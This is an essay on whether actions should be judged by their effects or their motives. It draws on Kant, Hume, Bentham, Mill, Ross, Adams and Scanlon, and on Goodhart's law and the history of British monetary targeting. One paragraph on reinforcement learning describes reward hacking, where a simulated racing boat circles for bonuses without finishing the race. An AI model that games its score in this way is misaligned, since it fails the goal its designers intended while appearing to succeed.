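# Judging action by its effects or by its motive: how proxies for a goal go wrong

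## What is judged when an action is judged

People judge an action by its effects, meaning whatever it brings about, and by its motive, meaning the consideration or drive that moved the agent to act. The two usually lead to the same judgment, because kind people mostly help and malicious people mostly harm. Moral philosophers have long been interested in the cases where they lead to different judgments. These cases also matter to economists, statisticians and the engineers who train AI systems, all of whom deal with evaluators who want one thing from an agent but can observe only another.

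In *From Kant's Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysic of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant describes a shopkeeper who charges everyone the same fixed price, even an inexperienced customer such as a child. He does this because honesty is good for business where there is plenty of trade. Another shopkeeper might charge the same fixed price because he thinks cheating is wrong. Customers would pay the same price and get the same change from both men, so they could not tell from the sale which motive a shopkeeper had.

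Kant concludes that his shopkeeper acted from self-interest alone, on the ground that "his own advantage required it". But a principled shopkeeper in a busy market also profits from honesty, so the profit does not settle what moved him. The selfish motive is better read as part of the description of the case, which Kant knows because he invented the shopkeeper. People who evaluate real actions cannot know the motive in this way.

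### From the goal to the measurement

Suppose a town council wants shops to treat customers fairly, including customers who cannot tell a fair price from an unfair one. That is the *intended goal*, meaning what the evaluator or designer wants achieved. The shopkeeper need not share this goal. His *motive*, in Kant's version, is to keep his trade. The motive leads to an *action*, charging the child the fixed price. The action has *effects*: the child goes home with the right change, the parents come back next week, and the shop's reputation improves a little. The council cannot watch every shop, so it relies on a *measurement*, such as the number of complaints it receives in a year.

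An action's motive, the action itself, its effects and the measure of those effects do not always match. Kant's shopkeeper has a motive that differs from the council's goal but still does what the council wants. A fair sale can turn out badly if the child drops the change down a drain on the way home. The complaint count can be low even when the effects are bad, and it is least reliable for the customers the council was most worried about, because a child who does not know the right price does not know to complain.

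Everyday speech often doesn't distinguish motive from *intention*, which is what the agent aims to do or bring about, including the means he chooses. When the selfish shopkeeper and the honest one serve the child, both intend to charge the fixed price, but their motives differ. One motive can also produce opposite intentions. A dealer who cares only about profit will intend to charge fairly in a crowded market, but may intend to overcharge a traveller who will never be back. So an evaluator who knows what someone intended to do may still have no idea what that person will intend to do tomorrow.

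Effects can also be sorted into kinds. Some are *aimed at*, either for their own sake or as a means to something else. Others are *foreseen* but not aimed at. The shopkeeper knows that his fixed price will draw customers away from the rival across the street, but he would charge it even if the rival did not exist. Still others are *unforeseen*, as when a child who has learned to trust shopkeepers gets cheated in the next town. A rough test for telling the first two kinds apart is whether the agent would count the action as a failure if the effect did not come about. If fair prices brought the selfish shopkeeper no returning customers, his policy would have failed. The honest shopkeeper would be sorry about the lost trade but would go on charging the same price. The shop's good name is therefore an aimed-at effect for the selfish man and a merely foreseen effect for the honest one. An observer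 could list every effect of a sale and still not know which of them the seller aimed at.

### Four combinations

Motives and effects can each be good or bad, which gives four cases.

A woman sees that her neighbour's car will not start, feels sorry for him and drives him to the hospital in time for his appointment. Her motive and its effect are both good. Another neighbour, just as kind, brings soup to a sick friend without knowing that the friend is allergic to one of the ingredients, and the friend ends up in hospital. Here the motive is good but the effect is bad. A man who hates his landlord reports the building's wiring to the authorities purely to cause him trouble, and the inspector finds a fault that would have burned the building down. His motive is bad but the effect is very good. Motive and effect are both bad when someone who envies a colleague spreads a false rumour about her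 and she loses her job.

An evaluator who looks only at effects and one who looks only at motives will agree about the drive to the hospital and the rumour, but disagree about the soup and the wiring. If they always agreed, it would hardly matter which method anyone used.

The grid oversimplifies some cases, though. Kant's shopkeeper does not fit it well, because wanting to stay in business is not a bad motive in the way that spite is. Kant says the shopkeeper's honesty has no moral worth, but he does not call him wicked. He is nearly as strict with people who help others because they enjoy it, granting that their conduct deserves "praise and encouragement, but not esteem". Most readers would say these people have good motives. Moral theories differ on what counts as a good motive and on whether the motive has any bearing on whether the act was right.

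### When the measurement becomes the target

The last link of the chain has been studied in its own right. A *proxy* is a measurable quantity used in place of the intended goal, as the council uses complaints in place of fair treatment. People use proxies because the goal is slow, expensive or impossible to observe. It is sensible to watch a proxy that has moved with the goal in the past, but problems begin when someone starts to act on it.

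Charles Goodhart, an economist then advising the Bank of England, gave this difficulty its best-known name at a conference in Sydney in 1975. *Goodhart's law* (2018), an unsigned repost of a first-person account that is evidently his own, explains the background. In the early 1970s central banks wanted to control inflation but could not set it directly, so they looked for something easier to control that moved with it, and chose the quantity of money. Money can be counted in several ways, and each country tended to choose the measure that had shown the steadiest relationship with nominal incomes (the total of incomes in current prices). By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The oil shock and the property boom and bust could explain some of this, but Goodhart noticed that the breakdowns seemed worst for the measures that the authorities had picked as targets. This led to his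 law, that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes".

The same account describes Goodhart's law as a humorous, throwaway line based on limited observation, and he did not mean it as a theorem. In Radix UK's *Big data*, Goodhart told an interviewer that he is better known for it than for perhaps hundreds of more serious articles. The 1975 evidence does not establish a general law either, because anyone who picks the best-looking series out of several should expect it to do somewhat worse afterwards, even if nobody changes their behaviour.

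The account does add a mechanism, however. People under a control change what they do because they now have a reason to meet the target. The authorities also have a reason to show that they have hit their own target, so they may change their behaviour too, or ignore manipulation of the figures that they notice. In the town with the complaint count, shopkeepers might learn to talk customers out of complaining, and a council that had promised fewer complaints might not investigate the drop very closely.

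A larger example arose in Britain after the remark. In his memoir *Whither Now?*, Goodhart (1997) recalls that the Conservative government elected in 1979 built its financial strategy around a target for £M3, a broad measure of money that includes bank deposits. The Bank of England warned that the link between £M3 and nominal incomes was not reliable enough for the government to depend on it so heavily. The government still published precise targets without caveats, so that the policy would look firm. At the time, a scheme nicknamed the "corset" limited how fast banks could expand their interest-bearing deposits, and banks had found ways to route business around it, which kept that business out of £M3. The authorities removed the corset in the summer of 1980. Goodhart and his colleagues had forecast that £M3 would rise by somewhat over 2% in the month as the business came back, but it rose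 by nearly 5%.

So the number had been flattering while the control was on, and it became embarrassing when the control came off. £M3 then went on growing fast in the early 1980s, and nominal incomes did not surge with it. Interest rates, the exchange rate and the rules on moving capital abroad were all changing in the same years, which makes it hard to say how much of the breakdown the targeting itself caused. A central banker's quip sums up the experience: "We did not leave the monetary aggregates; they left us". (Goodhart's memoir credits it to John Crow of the Bank of Canada, while the reposted account gives a slightly different version to his predecessor, Governor Bouey.)

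The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the version of Goodhart's law that most people now quote: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure" (quoted in FORRT's *Goodhart’s Law*, an entry in a glossary for researchers). It comes from *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), her paper on the auditing of British universities, which argued that audit "has a life of its own that jeopardizes the life it audits". She had examinations in mind. The more everyone expects students to get an upper second-class degree, the less that degree distinguishes one student from another. Strathern was adapting Keith Hoskin, who had written a year earlier that every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure.

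Goodhart wrote that a relationship between two quantities will "tend" to fail, while Strathern wrote about a single measure and made the failure sound certain and complete. Her version is easier to remember but harder to defend, since many targets remain somewhat informative after people start aiming at them. Goodhart has kept to his original wording. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) quotes the 1975 sentence and applies it to prediction formulas like those lenders use to score borrowers, in a model where people who know the formula can alter their own data at a cost.

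Writers on AI usually state the law in terms of optimisation, which means searching hard for whatever scores highest. Bloom and Nesov, in *Goodhart's Law*, say that a proxy stops being a good one when it becomes the target of optimisation. They illustrate this with a story about a Soviet factory that made large numbers of tiny shoes because its overseers judged it by the number it produced. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of intelligent agents, describes optimisation as amplifying slight differences between what people say they want and what they really want. This can happen in several distinct ways, which call for different remedies.

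Much of the AI work concerns *reinforcement learning*, in which a system tries out actions, a scoring rule gives the results a number called the *reward*, and the training procedure adjusts the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The designers choose the rule to stand for what they want, but the adjustments depend only on the score, and the trained system does not necessarily pursue either the score or the designers' goal. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), a theoretical paper, treats a training objective as at best a proxy for the true one. The trade site TDWI (2026) recounts a well-known failure in which a simulated racing boat learned to drive in circles collecting bonuses instead of finishing the race. Researchers call this *reward hacking*, which means getting a high score in a way that fails the intended goal.

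### Two questions

The effects of an action reveal the motive behind it when the possible motives recommend different actions. In Kant's busy market they do not, because self-interest and honesty recommend the same price. Kant also points out that, in general, other causes could have produced the same effects without any good will. A traveller who does not know the price and will never return is a far better test of the shopkeeper's motive than a hundred regular customers. Unfortunately, when someone could gain by cheating, usually nobody is checking.

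Someone who already knows an action's effects may still need to know its motive to predict what the person will do elsewhere. A customer who has just bought a bag of sugar at a fair price may not care why the price was fair. The owner of a chain of shops has every reason to care if he is thinking of sending the shopkeeper to run a branch on a remote road. In the preface to *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant argues that conduct that follows the moral law on some other ground does so in a way that is "contingent and precarious", because that ground will now and then produce lawful actions but more often unlawful ones. He offers no evidence for "more often", and it is probably false for shopkeepers in busy towns. But it is hard to dispute the weaker claim that a selfish shopkeeper's honesty depends on his customers coming back, which they don't do on the remote road.

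Whether the effects or the motive is the proxy therefore depends on what the evaluator wants to know. The owner of the chain wants to know the motive but has only past sales to go on, so she uses the effects as the proxy. A parent sending a child to an unfamiliar shop wants the child to get the right change and may use the shopkeeper's apparent character to predict that, so for the parent the motive is the proxy. This proxy can fail like any other, because once parents start choosing shops by how sincere the owner seems, a shopkeeper who cares only for profit has a good reason to seem sincere.

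## Whether the motive makes an act right or wrong

The owner of a chain of shops may want to know a shopkeeper's motive only because it helps her predict what he will do on a remote road. Many people think a bad motive can also make an act wrong. Steven Sverdlik's *Consequentialism, Moral Motivation and the Deontic Relevance of Motives* compares two women who tell the police where a fugitive is hiding, Jane for revenge and Anita out of public spirit. Someone who thinks that Jane acts wrongly and Anita rightly is treating the motive as part of what makes an act right or wrong. Someone else might say that both women act rightly and that their motives show only that Anita is the better person.

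### Hume and Kant on what deserves praise

David Hume, in *Treatise III* (1740), argued that anyone asking where moral judgments come from should look at a person's character, never at a single action, because actions are over quickly and only character lasts long enough to explain why we love or hate someone. He granted that actions are better evidence of character than words, or even than wishes and feelings, but he thought they earn praise or blame only as evidence. In his discussion of justice, he treated actions as external signs, which we rely on because we cannot look into other people's minds. On this view, an action is a proxy for the motive, much as a complaint count is a proxy for fair treatment.

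This led Hume to a puzzle. If an action gets its merit from its motive, the original motive cannot be the wish to do something meritorious, because the action has no merit until some motive supplies it. In Hume's example, we blame a father who neglects his child because the neglect shows a lack of affection. A father who feels no affection may still do everything an affectionate father does, out of a sense of duty. But Hume thought the duty exists only because people already expect the affection.

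Hume's account works better for deciding whom to praise than for deciding what to do. Knowing that affection is praiseworthy doesn't help a father choose between two doctors for his child. Hume also mostly explained our approval of a character by how useful or agreeable it is, either to the person who has it or to others. So effects still matter to Hume, but as a reason for valuing one sort of character over another.

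Kant disagreed with Hume, who treated duty as a substitute for affection. Kant thought that affection, however likeable, adds nothing to an act's moral worth. He asks us to imagine a kind man whose own grief has wiped out his sympathy for others, but who makes himself help someone simply because he ought to. Kant says the man's help has genuine moral worth for the first time.

Kant thinks an act without moral worth can still be right, as when a shopkeeper charges a fair price out of self-interest. But to decide whether an act is permissible, he asks whether everyone could act on the agent's principle, and that principle usually includes the agent's purpose, as in "I will make a false promise in order to get money." The purpose is part of what the agent means to do, so it is an intention and not just a motive.

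### Bentham on bad motives

Jeremy Bentham, a utilitarian, judged acts by how much happiness they produce for everyone they affect. In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), he argued that no kind of motive is bad in itself. He defined a motive as the prospect of some pleasure, or of avoiding some pain. Since he held that pleasure is the only thing good in itself and pain the only thing bad in itself, he concluded that we can call motives good or bad only because of their effects. In his later *A Table of the Springs of Action*, he restated the point and added that no sort of motive has a special claim to be called good either.

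Bentham's argument depends on the claim that every pleasure is good. Someone who thinks that enjoying another person's pain is bad, even when it has no further effects, will reject that claim and everything Bentham infers from it.

Bentham's remarks about language are more convincing. Many names for motives imply approval or disapproval. "Lust" and "avarice" sound bad and "piety" and "honour" sound good, so a person who says that avarice led to a useful act seems to contradict himself. In Bentham's catalogue of motives, "physical desire" is the neutral name for what people call "sensuality" when they disapprove, and it has no approving name. People who argue that a motive is always bad may only be refusing to use the bad name when the results are good.

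Sverdlik finds three reasons in Bentham why the same motive can have different effects. First, circumstances differ, so the desire to stay alive may lead someone to kill a person in one situation and save a person in another. Second, beliefs differ, so two people who want to please God will act differently if they disagree about what God wants. Third, a motive like benevolence can be wide or narrow, so a man who cares only about his family may be unjust to everyone else on their behalf. Bentham still ranked motives by their usual effects, with general goodwill at the top and revenge near the bottom. But he thought a court should look at the effects in each case, and he was happy for a victim to bring a criminal to trial out of revenge.

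Robert Adams (1976), in *Motive Utilitarianism*, objects that Bentham got this result by describing motives in very little detail. "The desire for money" could lead to almost anything, while "the desire to get this widow's money by forging her signature" could lead to much less. But a description that detailed includes the forger's plan, so we are then judging his intention along with his motive.

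### Mill's drowning man and Davies's tyrant

In *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill wrote that "the motive has nothing to do with the morality of the action", though it has much to do with the worth of the agent. On this view, a man who saves someone from drowning does right whether he acts from duty or hopes for a reward, and a man who betrays a friend's trust does wrong even if he does it to help another friend to whom he owes more.

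Some critics thought utilitarians wanted everyone always to act for the good of humanity. Mill replied that they had confused the standard for judging acts with the motive for doing them. He estimated that people do 99% of their actions from motives other than duty, and he thought they were right to. John Austin, an earlier utilitarian whom Sverdlik quotes, said that no sound utilitarian ever thought a lover should kiss his mistress "with an eye to the common weal".

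The Reverend J. Llewelyn Davies objected with two cases, and Mill added a footnote to discuss them. In the first, a tyrant's enemy jumps into the sea to escape, and the tyrant pulls him out to torture him. Davies asked whether it would be clear to call that rescue morally right. In the second, a man betrays a friend's trust because keeping it would fatally harm the friend or someone close to him. Davies doubted that this is as much a crime as betraying the friend from the meanest motive.

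Mill answered that Davies had confused motive with intention. The tyrant differs from an ordinary rescuer in what he means to do, not only in what he feels, because the rescue is only the first step in an act far worse than letting the man drown. Mill wrote that the morality of an action "depends entirely upon the intention". A motive that doesn't change the act doesn't change its morality, though we may learn a good deal about the agent's character from it.

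This is a good answer to the charge Davies made. His example cannot show that a motive alone changes whether an act is right, because the tyrant has a different plan from other rescuers. Davies would have needed two rescuers who planned to do the same things but had different motives.

It is less clear that the rescue and the torture are one act. Adams, discussing another case, notes that we do not say someone rightly jumped from a burning building and then wrongly hit the ground, because after jumping he had nothing left to decide. The tyrant, with his enemy lying on the deck, could still decide to let him go. That suggests two acts, and Mill could have said that the tyrant did the right thing by pulling the man out and then did something terrible.

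However, a utilitarian cannot ignore the torture when judging the rescue, because the rescue makes it possible. If the tyrant is certain to torture the man, pulling him out has worse effects than leaving him. In that case, the effects explain what is wrong with the rescue, and the intention matters because it shows what will follow. Suppose instead that the tyrant dies just after pulling the man aboard, and the man goes home. The rescue was still wrong if morality depends entirely on the intention, but a utilitarian who goes by what actually happened would have to call it right.

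Mill's distinction also creates a problem for his own examples. If the torture belongs to the tyrant's act because he rescues the man in order to torture him, then helping the second friend should belong to the betrayer's act for the same reason. Mill had presented this as a case where only the motive was unusual. He can still say that the help does not make up for the betrayal, but then he is weighing the man's aim. He never answers Davies's second case, where the aim is to prevent a death and might well make up for the betrayal.

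### How a motive can change the effects

Sverdlik tentatively suggests that Mill's claim really rests on a simpler argument. The motive comes before an act and the consequences come after it, so if only consequences make acts right, the motive comes too early to matter.

Sverdlik thinks a motive keeps guiding an act after the act has begun. A driver who wants to reach a concert speeds up when she is running late. Someone who kills for revenge may leave the victim's wallet, which a robber would take. A man who kisses his mistress for the good of society will probably not kiss her well. By changing how someone acts, a motive can also change the act's effects.

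He illustrates this with two granddaughters. One visits her grandmother because she loves playing cards with her. The other dislikes the visits and comes only from duty, and though she tries to hide her feelings, her grandmother notices. Sverdlik assigns units of happiness to the girl and her grandmother and adds them up:

| | Visit today | Stay away |
|---|---|---|
| Girl who likes the visits | 10 + 10 = 20 | 10 − 5 = 5 |
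| Girl who goes from duty | −5 − 5 = −10 | 10 − 5 = 5 |

On these figures the first girl should visit and the second should stay away. Sverdlik concludes that a utilitarian can sometimes hold that the motive determines whether an act is right. He does not think this happens often, and he agrees with Mill about the drowning man.

The example counts against Mill's boldest sentence, but the motive of duty may not be the problem. The grandmother is unhappy because the girl is visibly bored, and she would not be if the girl had come from duty and then enjoyed herself. Mill could also reply that in his footnote he said only that a motive does not matter *when it makes no difference in the act*, and a sulky visit is a different act from a cheerful one.

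A motive can also count without changing what happens afterwards. The Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore thought that some attitudes, including love of what is right, are good in themselves. In Sverdlik's example, one act leads to 10 units of good and the alternative leads to 12, so the alternative seems better. But if the agent would do the first act from a motive worth 3 units in itself, its total rises to 13 and it becomes the right act. Moore denied that motives affect rightness. Sverdlik thinks Moore was mistaken, because the difference an act makes to the world includes the act itself, but he finds views like Moore's less plausible than the simpler view about effects.

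### Martineau's ranking and Sidgwick's reply

James Martineau, a Unitarian minister and philosopher, thought the utilitarians were wrong to judge acts by their effects. In *Types of Ethical Theory* (1885), he argued that several impulses compete in one mind, and that an act is right when the agent follows the higher impulse and wrong when he follows the lower. He ranked the impulses in a long list, with vindictiveness near the bottom, resentment near the middle, compassion near the top and reverence above everything else. A man who feels like staying in his armchair but also feels sorry for a sick friend should visit the friend, because compassion ranks above the love of ease. Martineau did use consequences, but mainly to work out how best to act on the higher impulse.

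The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick replied in later editions of *The Methods of Ethics* that no such list can settle every conflict. Most natural impulses do some good in some situations, and people can follow a higher one in situations where they should not. A magistrate may feel both compassion for a violent man and resentment at what he did. If the magistrate always follows compassion because it ranks higher, he will release people who go on to hurt others. Sverdlik notes that Sidgwick thought even malevolence could do some good by prompting people to act in support of justice.

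A defender of Martineau might reasonably say that the magistrate should follow a wider compassion, which includes future victims. But we learn that this compassion is the higher one by thinking about what will happen to the victims, so we are then judging by effects rather than by the ranking of motives. The ranking may still be a useful rule for somebody who has no time to think, since people who follow compassion over vindictiveness will usually do less harm.

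Sidgwick judged an act by the effects that the agent foresees. Adams quotes him as saying that it is always wrong knowingly to do anything other than what one believes "to be most conducive to Universal Happiness". For moral judgment, he also preferred to count every foreseen effect as intended, whether or not the agent wants it. This makes it hard for an agent to escape responsibility by saying that he had his mind on something else. It also removes the distinction, which many people think is important, between harm that someone aims at and harm he merely expects.

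Sidgwick did not have to praise every useful motive. He pointed out that self-interest does society a great deal of good but is already so common that it needs little encouragement. Moore later separated act from agent even more sharply. He argued that to say a man deserves praise is to say that it would be right to praise him, which is a judgment about the act of praising. The man's original act might have been right or wrong.

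### Ross's argument from choice

W. D. Ross, an Oxford philosopher, was not a utilitarian. He thought that a promise binds us even when breaking it would do slightly more good. Yet he agreed with Mill that the motive does not make an act right, and his argument does not depend on adding up happiness. It comes from *The Right and the Good* (1930), whose opening chapter Crisp, in *The Right and the Morally Good* (2007), discusses paragraph by paragraph:

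1. If I ought to do something now, then I can do it now.
2. I cannot give myself a motive at a moment's notice just by choosing to have it, or make it strong enough to move me.
3. Therefore it cannot be my duty now to act from a particular motive.

Fink gives the example of a child drowning in a swimming pool in *Acting with Good Intentions*. I can choose to dive in, but if I do not care about the child, I cannot choose to care. Ross explained why in a chapter titled *The General Nature of What Is Right* (1939). To act from love is to believe that an act will help someone and to want to help them, and we cannot produce beliefs or desires on demand. We can cultivate them over time, and Ross thought we have a duty to do so.

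Philip Stratton-Lake, who edited Ross's book, doubts the first premise. Suppose I promise to drive you to the airport on Saturday and then sell my car on Friday. I can no longer drive you, but Stratton-Lake thinks I am still obliged to, since otherwise people could free themselves from promises by making them impossible to keep. Crisp replies that we can criticise me without that assumption, because I ought to have kept my promise and not sold the car, and I was once able to do both. Crisp's reply seems right, and it suits Ross, since a man who has let himself become heartless may be to blame for that even if he cannot feel compassion now.

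The second premise is easier to dispute. L. A. Reid argued against Ross that everyone has some capacity for a sense of duty and is free to call on it. Ross answered that a person who is not already moved by duty cannot effectively choose to be, and can at most start on something that will change him gradually. Ross offered no evidence for this psychological claim beyond asking readers to consider their own minds. It is probably true of a man who has never cared about anyone. But a tired nurse who reminds herself how frightened her patient is may find within a few seconds that she is acting from sympathy again, and that may be quick enough to make the premise false in her case.

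There is also a gap between the premises and the conclusion, because a person may already have both a good motive and a bad one. Ross considered someone who wants to help A and also wants to injure B, and who could act on either wish. He agreed that this person ought to help A, but said that the person already loves A, so the only thing left to choose is the act which that love prompts.

Ross had another argument, which applies only to the motive of duty. Suppose it is my duty to repay a loan *from a sense of duty*. My motive must then be the thought that it is my duty to repay the loan. But that thought is false, because we supposed that my duty is to repay the loan from a sense of duty, not merely to repay it. If I correct the thought by adding "from a sense of duty", the same problem arises in the corrected thought, and so on forever. Hume had noticed a similar circle and concluded that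 some other motive must come first. Ross concluded that our duty is only to do certain things, whatever our motive.

Ross held that people trying to decide what they ought to do think about promises and other people's welfare, not about the merits of their own motives. One story seems to be an exception. Plato, angry with a slave, told him that he would have punished him if he had been calm. G. C. Field used the story to support the view that we judge acts by their motives. Ross thought that Plato distrusted his own judgment while angry and wanted to avoid a mistake. Someone who notices that he badly wants a certain conclusion has reason to recheck his reasoning, but wanting the conclusion does not show that it is wrong.

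H. W. B. Joseph, another Oxford philosopher, objected that nobody can separate an act from its motive. One man eats a plate of oysters because he likes them, another to avoid offending his host, and a third to stop a neighbour he dislikes from having a second helping. Joseph said these were three different acts. Ross replied that they can differ in moral goodness and still all be right or all be wrong. Similarly, every musical note has a pitch and a loudness, but we can discuss its pitch without saying how loud it is.

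Ross then had to explain what is wrong with a man who pays all his debts for selfish reasons. He said the man does his duty each time he pays, but the payments have no moral worth, and the man neglects his duty to improve his own character. This accepts most of the criticism of the selfish payer, and it leaves the creditor with the same money and the same right to it, which seems correct. In *Right Act, Virtuous Motive*, Thomas Hurka explains that right acts and good motives often but not always go together, even if neither defines the other, because each is related in its own way to something more basic.

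### Acting on intentions instead of motives

In *Morals from Motives* (2001), as Fink describes it, Michael Slote made the rightness of an act depend entirely on the agent's inner motives. Ramon Das replied with the example of a man who dives into a pool to save a child only because he wants to sleep with the child's mother. It seems that Slote must call the rescue wrong, even though the child will drown if the man doesn't act on the only motive he has.

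Daniel Doviak describes a man so wicked that he will either hurt an innocent person out of malice or refrain only because he is afraid of prison. Slote answers that a malevolent man who holds back is not expressing his malevolence, so he does nothing wrong. Fink thinks this is too quick, because fear is also a poor motive and the man has no better one.

Fink proposes judging acts by intentions, which he says we can choose. A doctor may withdraw life support to spare a dying patient pain or to save the hospital money. The two acts look the same from the outside, but Fink calls the first compassionate and the second callous. The doctor can try to relieve the patient's pain even if she feels no compassion, so Fink avoids Ross's objection in many cases.

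In some cases, Fink does not clearly avoid the problem that motives are hard to choose. He says that an honest act requires telling the truth as an end in itself, not as a means to something else. A jealous friend can choose to give his honest opinion of a painting, but it is much harder to see how he can choose, on the spot, to give it as an end in itself rather than to hurt the painter. Choosing what to treat as an end in itself may be almost as difficult as choosing what to care about.

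### The best motives and the best acts

*Act utilitarianism* is the view that we should always do whatever produces the most happiness. Adams applies the same test to motives. Under what he calls *motive utilitarianism*, one pattern of motives is morally better than another to the extent that having it produces more happiness. Adams argues that the best motives are not necessarily the ones that lead to the best acts.

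His example is Jack, an art lover visiting Chartres cathedral for the first time. Jack planned to stay for the morning but is so excited that he stays all day. He will miss dinner, struggle to find a bed, and drive for hours at night, which he hates. He is now looking at carvings on the choir screen that he doesn't enjoy very much and won't remember well. He knows he would be happier on balance if he skipped them and left earlier. He stays because he cares more about seeing everything in the cathedral than about producing the most happiness.

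By act-utilitarian standards Jack is doing something wrong. But a Jack who cared more about efficiency would have enjoyed the whole cathedral less. Suppose that his enthusiasm makes the visit worth 50 units of happiness and that lingering at the less interesting carvings costs him 5, which leaves 45. A cooler Jack leaves on time but gets only 30 from the visit. The enthusiastic motive is better even though it leads to worse choices. (These numbers are invented, and Adams gives none.)

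Ideally, Jack would be just as enthusiastic and also leave on time, for a total of 50, but Adams thinks he could not keep the enthusiasm without its inconvenient effects. In his view, someone who is anxious to get as much happiness as possible out of a day will usually enjoy it less. He offers no experiment to support this, but most people who have travelled with a strict timetable will find it plausible. The argument also requires the good effects to come from the motive and not from the time at the choir screen. Jack looked at the carvings there because he was already in the mood that made the rest of the cathedral enjoyable, and looking at them did not add to that enjoyment.

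Adams uses the example of Martha and Mary to answer the objection that he has only found one more thing for an act utilitarian to do, which is to develop useful motives. Martha always tries to produce the most happiness. She has tried hard to develop absorbing interests that would make her and her friends happier, but she has failed. Mary has always had such interests. An act utilitarian has nothing to criticise in Martha's choices, because she has acted as well as she could. A motive utilitarian still has a reason to say that she has lived less well than Mary, whose motives were more useful.

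If Jack deliberately trained himself to be less concerned with happiness, the act utilitarian might also say that his lingering is just part of a larger right act. Adams uses his comparison with the jumper to answer this. Jack is free to walk away from the choir screen, so we can judge his choice to stay separately from his earlier decision to change.

Fred Feldman, in *Utilitarianism, Hedonism, and Desert* (1997), argues that act and motive utilitarianism are consistent if we state them properly. We can say without contradiction that Jack has the best motive and is doing something slightly wrong. Adams accepts that this alone does not make the theories incompatible, but he worries about how seriously to take the word "wrong". If the best sort of person would hardly care about leaving the choir screen on time, it is odd to say that Jack is morally obliged to do so. Adams suggests that we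 have a duty to do something only if the most useful kind of conscience would demand it. Such a conscience would ignore Jack's extra half-hour but would still object to shoplifting and small lies.

This is a practical difficulty for anyone who evaluates other people. A tutor who graded Jack's day one decision at a time would mark him down for his decision at the choir screen. If Jack responded by becoming someone who gets full marks for every decision, he might have a worse day at Chartres.

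### Scanlon and double effect

T. M. Scanlon (2008), in *Moral Dimensions*, compares two attacks in which intentions seem to matter far more than they did at Chartres. In the first, an air force bombs a military target knowing that some civilians will die, and in the second, terrorists kill the same number of civilians on purpose. Many people think the first attack might be permissible and the second is not. The *doctrine of double effect* explains this by what the attackers intend. McMahan (2009), in *Intention, Permissibility, Terrorism, and War*, states the doctrine as the view that it can be permissible to cause bad effects, even the deaths of innocent people, provided one does not intend them as an end or as a means. Defenders add that the good must be important enough to justify the harm.

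Scanlon thinks this explanation is mistaken. According to Grover's review of *Moral Dimensions*, he argues that the agent's reasons rarely affect whether an act is permissible. Part of the case against double effect, which Judith Jarvis Thomson also made, rests on the position of someone deciding what to do. As Holton puts it, that person should look outward at the action. A general who asks whether he may bomb a factory needs to know what it makes and who lives next door. It would be strange to tell him that the answer depends on what he hopes for when he gives the order. Ross had said much the same about people working out their duty.

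Scanlon still thinks motives matter. They help us predict how people will treat us later, and they affect what he calls the *meaning* of an act, its significance for the people involved given the agent's reasons. Sverdlik takes up his example of a student invited to the end-of-year dance. She may want to know whether the boy likes her or only wants to meet her popular friends, partly because this would help her predict how he will behave on the night. But she might also care even if she never expected to see him again. Sidgwick made a similar observation when he wrote that there is something "harsh and dry" about benefits given without affection. A person can have good reason to resent an invitation even if the other person was entitled to make it.

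William FitzPatrick (2003) gives one of several defences of double effect in *Acts, intentions, and moral permissibility*. He says that critics have misunderstood how intentions come into the doctrine. They think it makes permissibility depend on the character of the person acting, which would absurdly require a surgeon who hates her patient to refuse to perform a necessary operation. FitzPatrick distinguishes a type of act from a particular instance of it. On this approach, we can ask whether bombing a factory is the kind of thing people could justify without aiming at anyone's death, and one pilot's private hatred does not change the answer.

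Another reply is that an intention is a plan, and plans are what people choose when they deliberate. Suppose one pilot is sent to destroy a factory and another to kill the workers living beside it. The first will turn back if the factory has moved, but the second will go looking for the workers if they have left. A general who compares these plans is looking outward, at what each pilot will do. Mill treated the tyrant's plan in the same way.

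Scanlon can agree that the second plan is more dangerous, since he already thinks intentions help to predict conduct. The case is harder if the factory and the workers are both where the pilots expect, so that either pilot would drop the same bomb and kill the same people. Suppose destroying the factory is important enough to justify those deaths. Scanlon's view then seems to imply that the second pilot may drop the bomb, although his reasons are appalling. A defender of double effect who judges each pilot by his own plan will say he may not, because he aims to kill the workers. Anyone who sides with Scanlon here should probably also say that the tyrant was right to pull his enemy out of the sea, at least if the tyrant was going to die before he could hurt him.

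## How impulses produce effects and satisfactions nobody aimed at

The tyrant and the two pilots knew what they wanted before they acted, so it made sense to ask which results they were aiming at. People often act with much less idea of what they want. An *impulse* is a drive to act that need not include any idea of the act's results. A baby grabs a shiny spoon, and a man walking past a bakery turns towards the smell before he has thought about lunch. *Gratification* is the satisfaction that follows when someone acts on an impulse, whether or not he foresaw or wanted it.

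An impulse can grow into a settled motive. It prompts an act, and the act has effects the agent did not aim at. Some of these effects satisfy her. She remembers the satisfaction and acts again, partly to get it, and this has further effects she did not aim at.

Suppose a hungry girl called Ruth follows the smell of bread into a bakery, wanting only bread. She gets some and it tastes wonderful. The baker, who is lonely, also talks to her, she stays for an hour because the shop is warm, and her mother scolds her for coming home late.

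The next day Ruth has eaten a good lunch, but she goes back because she remembers the taste and liked the conversation. The baker gives her some dough to keep her busy, and a customer admires the roll she makes. She had not gone there to make a roll or to be praised for it.

By the third week Ruth comes in early to make rolls for customers to admire. Twenty years later she owns the bakery. Most of her customers have switched to cheaper factory bread and hardly anyone comments on hers, but she still throws away any loaf that isn't right. She first went to the bakery for bread, then for the taste and the company, then for praise, and finally because she wanted to make bread properly, though she never decided to change her motive.

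### Hunger aims at food

This story assumes that Ruth was hungry for bread and not for the pleasure of eating it. Joseph Butler, an Anglican clergyman, defended that assumption in the 1720s, in the eleventh of his *Fifteen Sermons Preached at the Rolls Chapel*. He distinguished self-love, a general desire for one's own happiness, from particular desires such as hunger, ambition, revenge and friendship. A person acting from self-love wants outside things only as a means to happiness, while a person acting from hunger wants only food.

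He argued that people enjoy eating food but not swallowing stones because they already have an appetite for food and none for stones. Without that difference, one would please them no more than the other. The appetite must therefore exist before the pleasure, and its object cannot be the pleasure.

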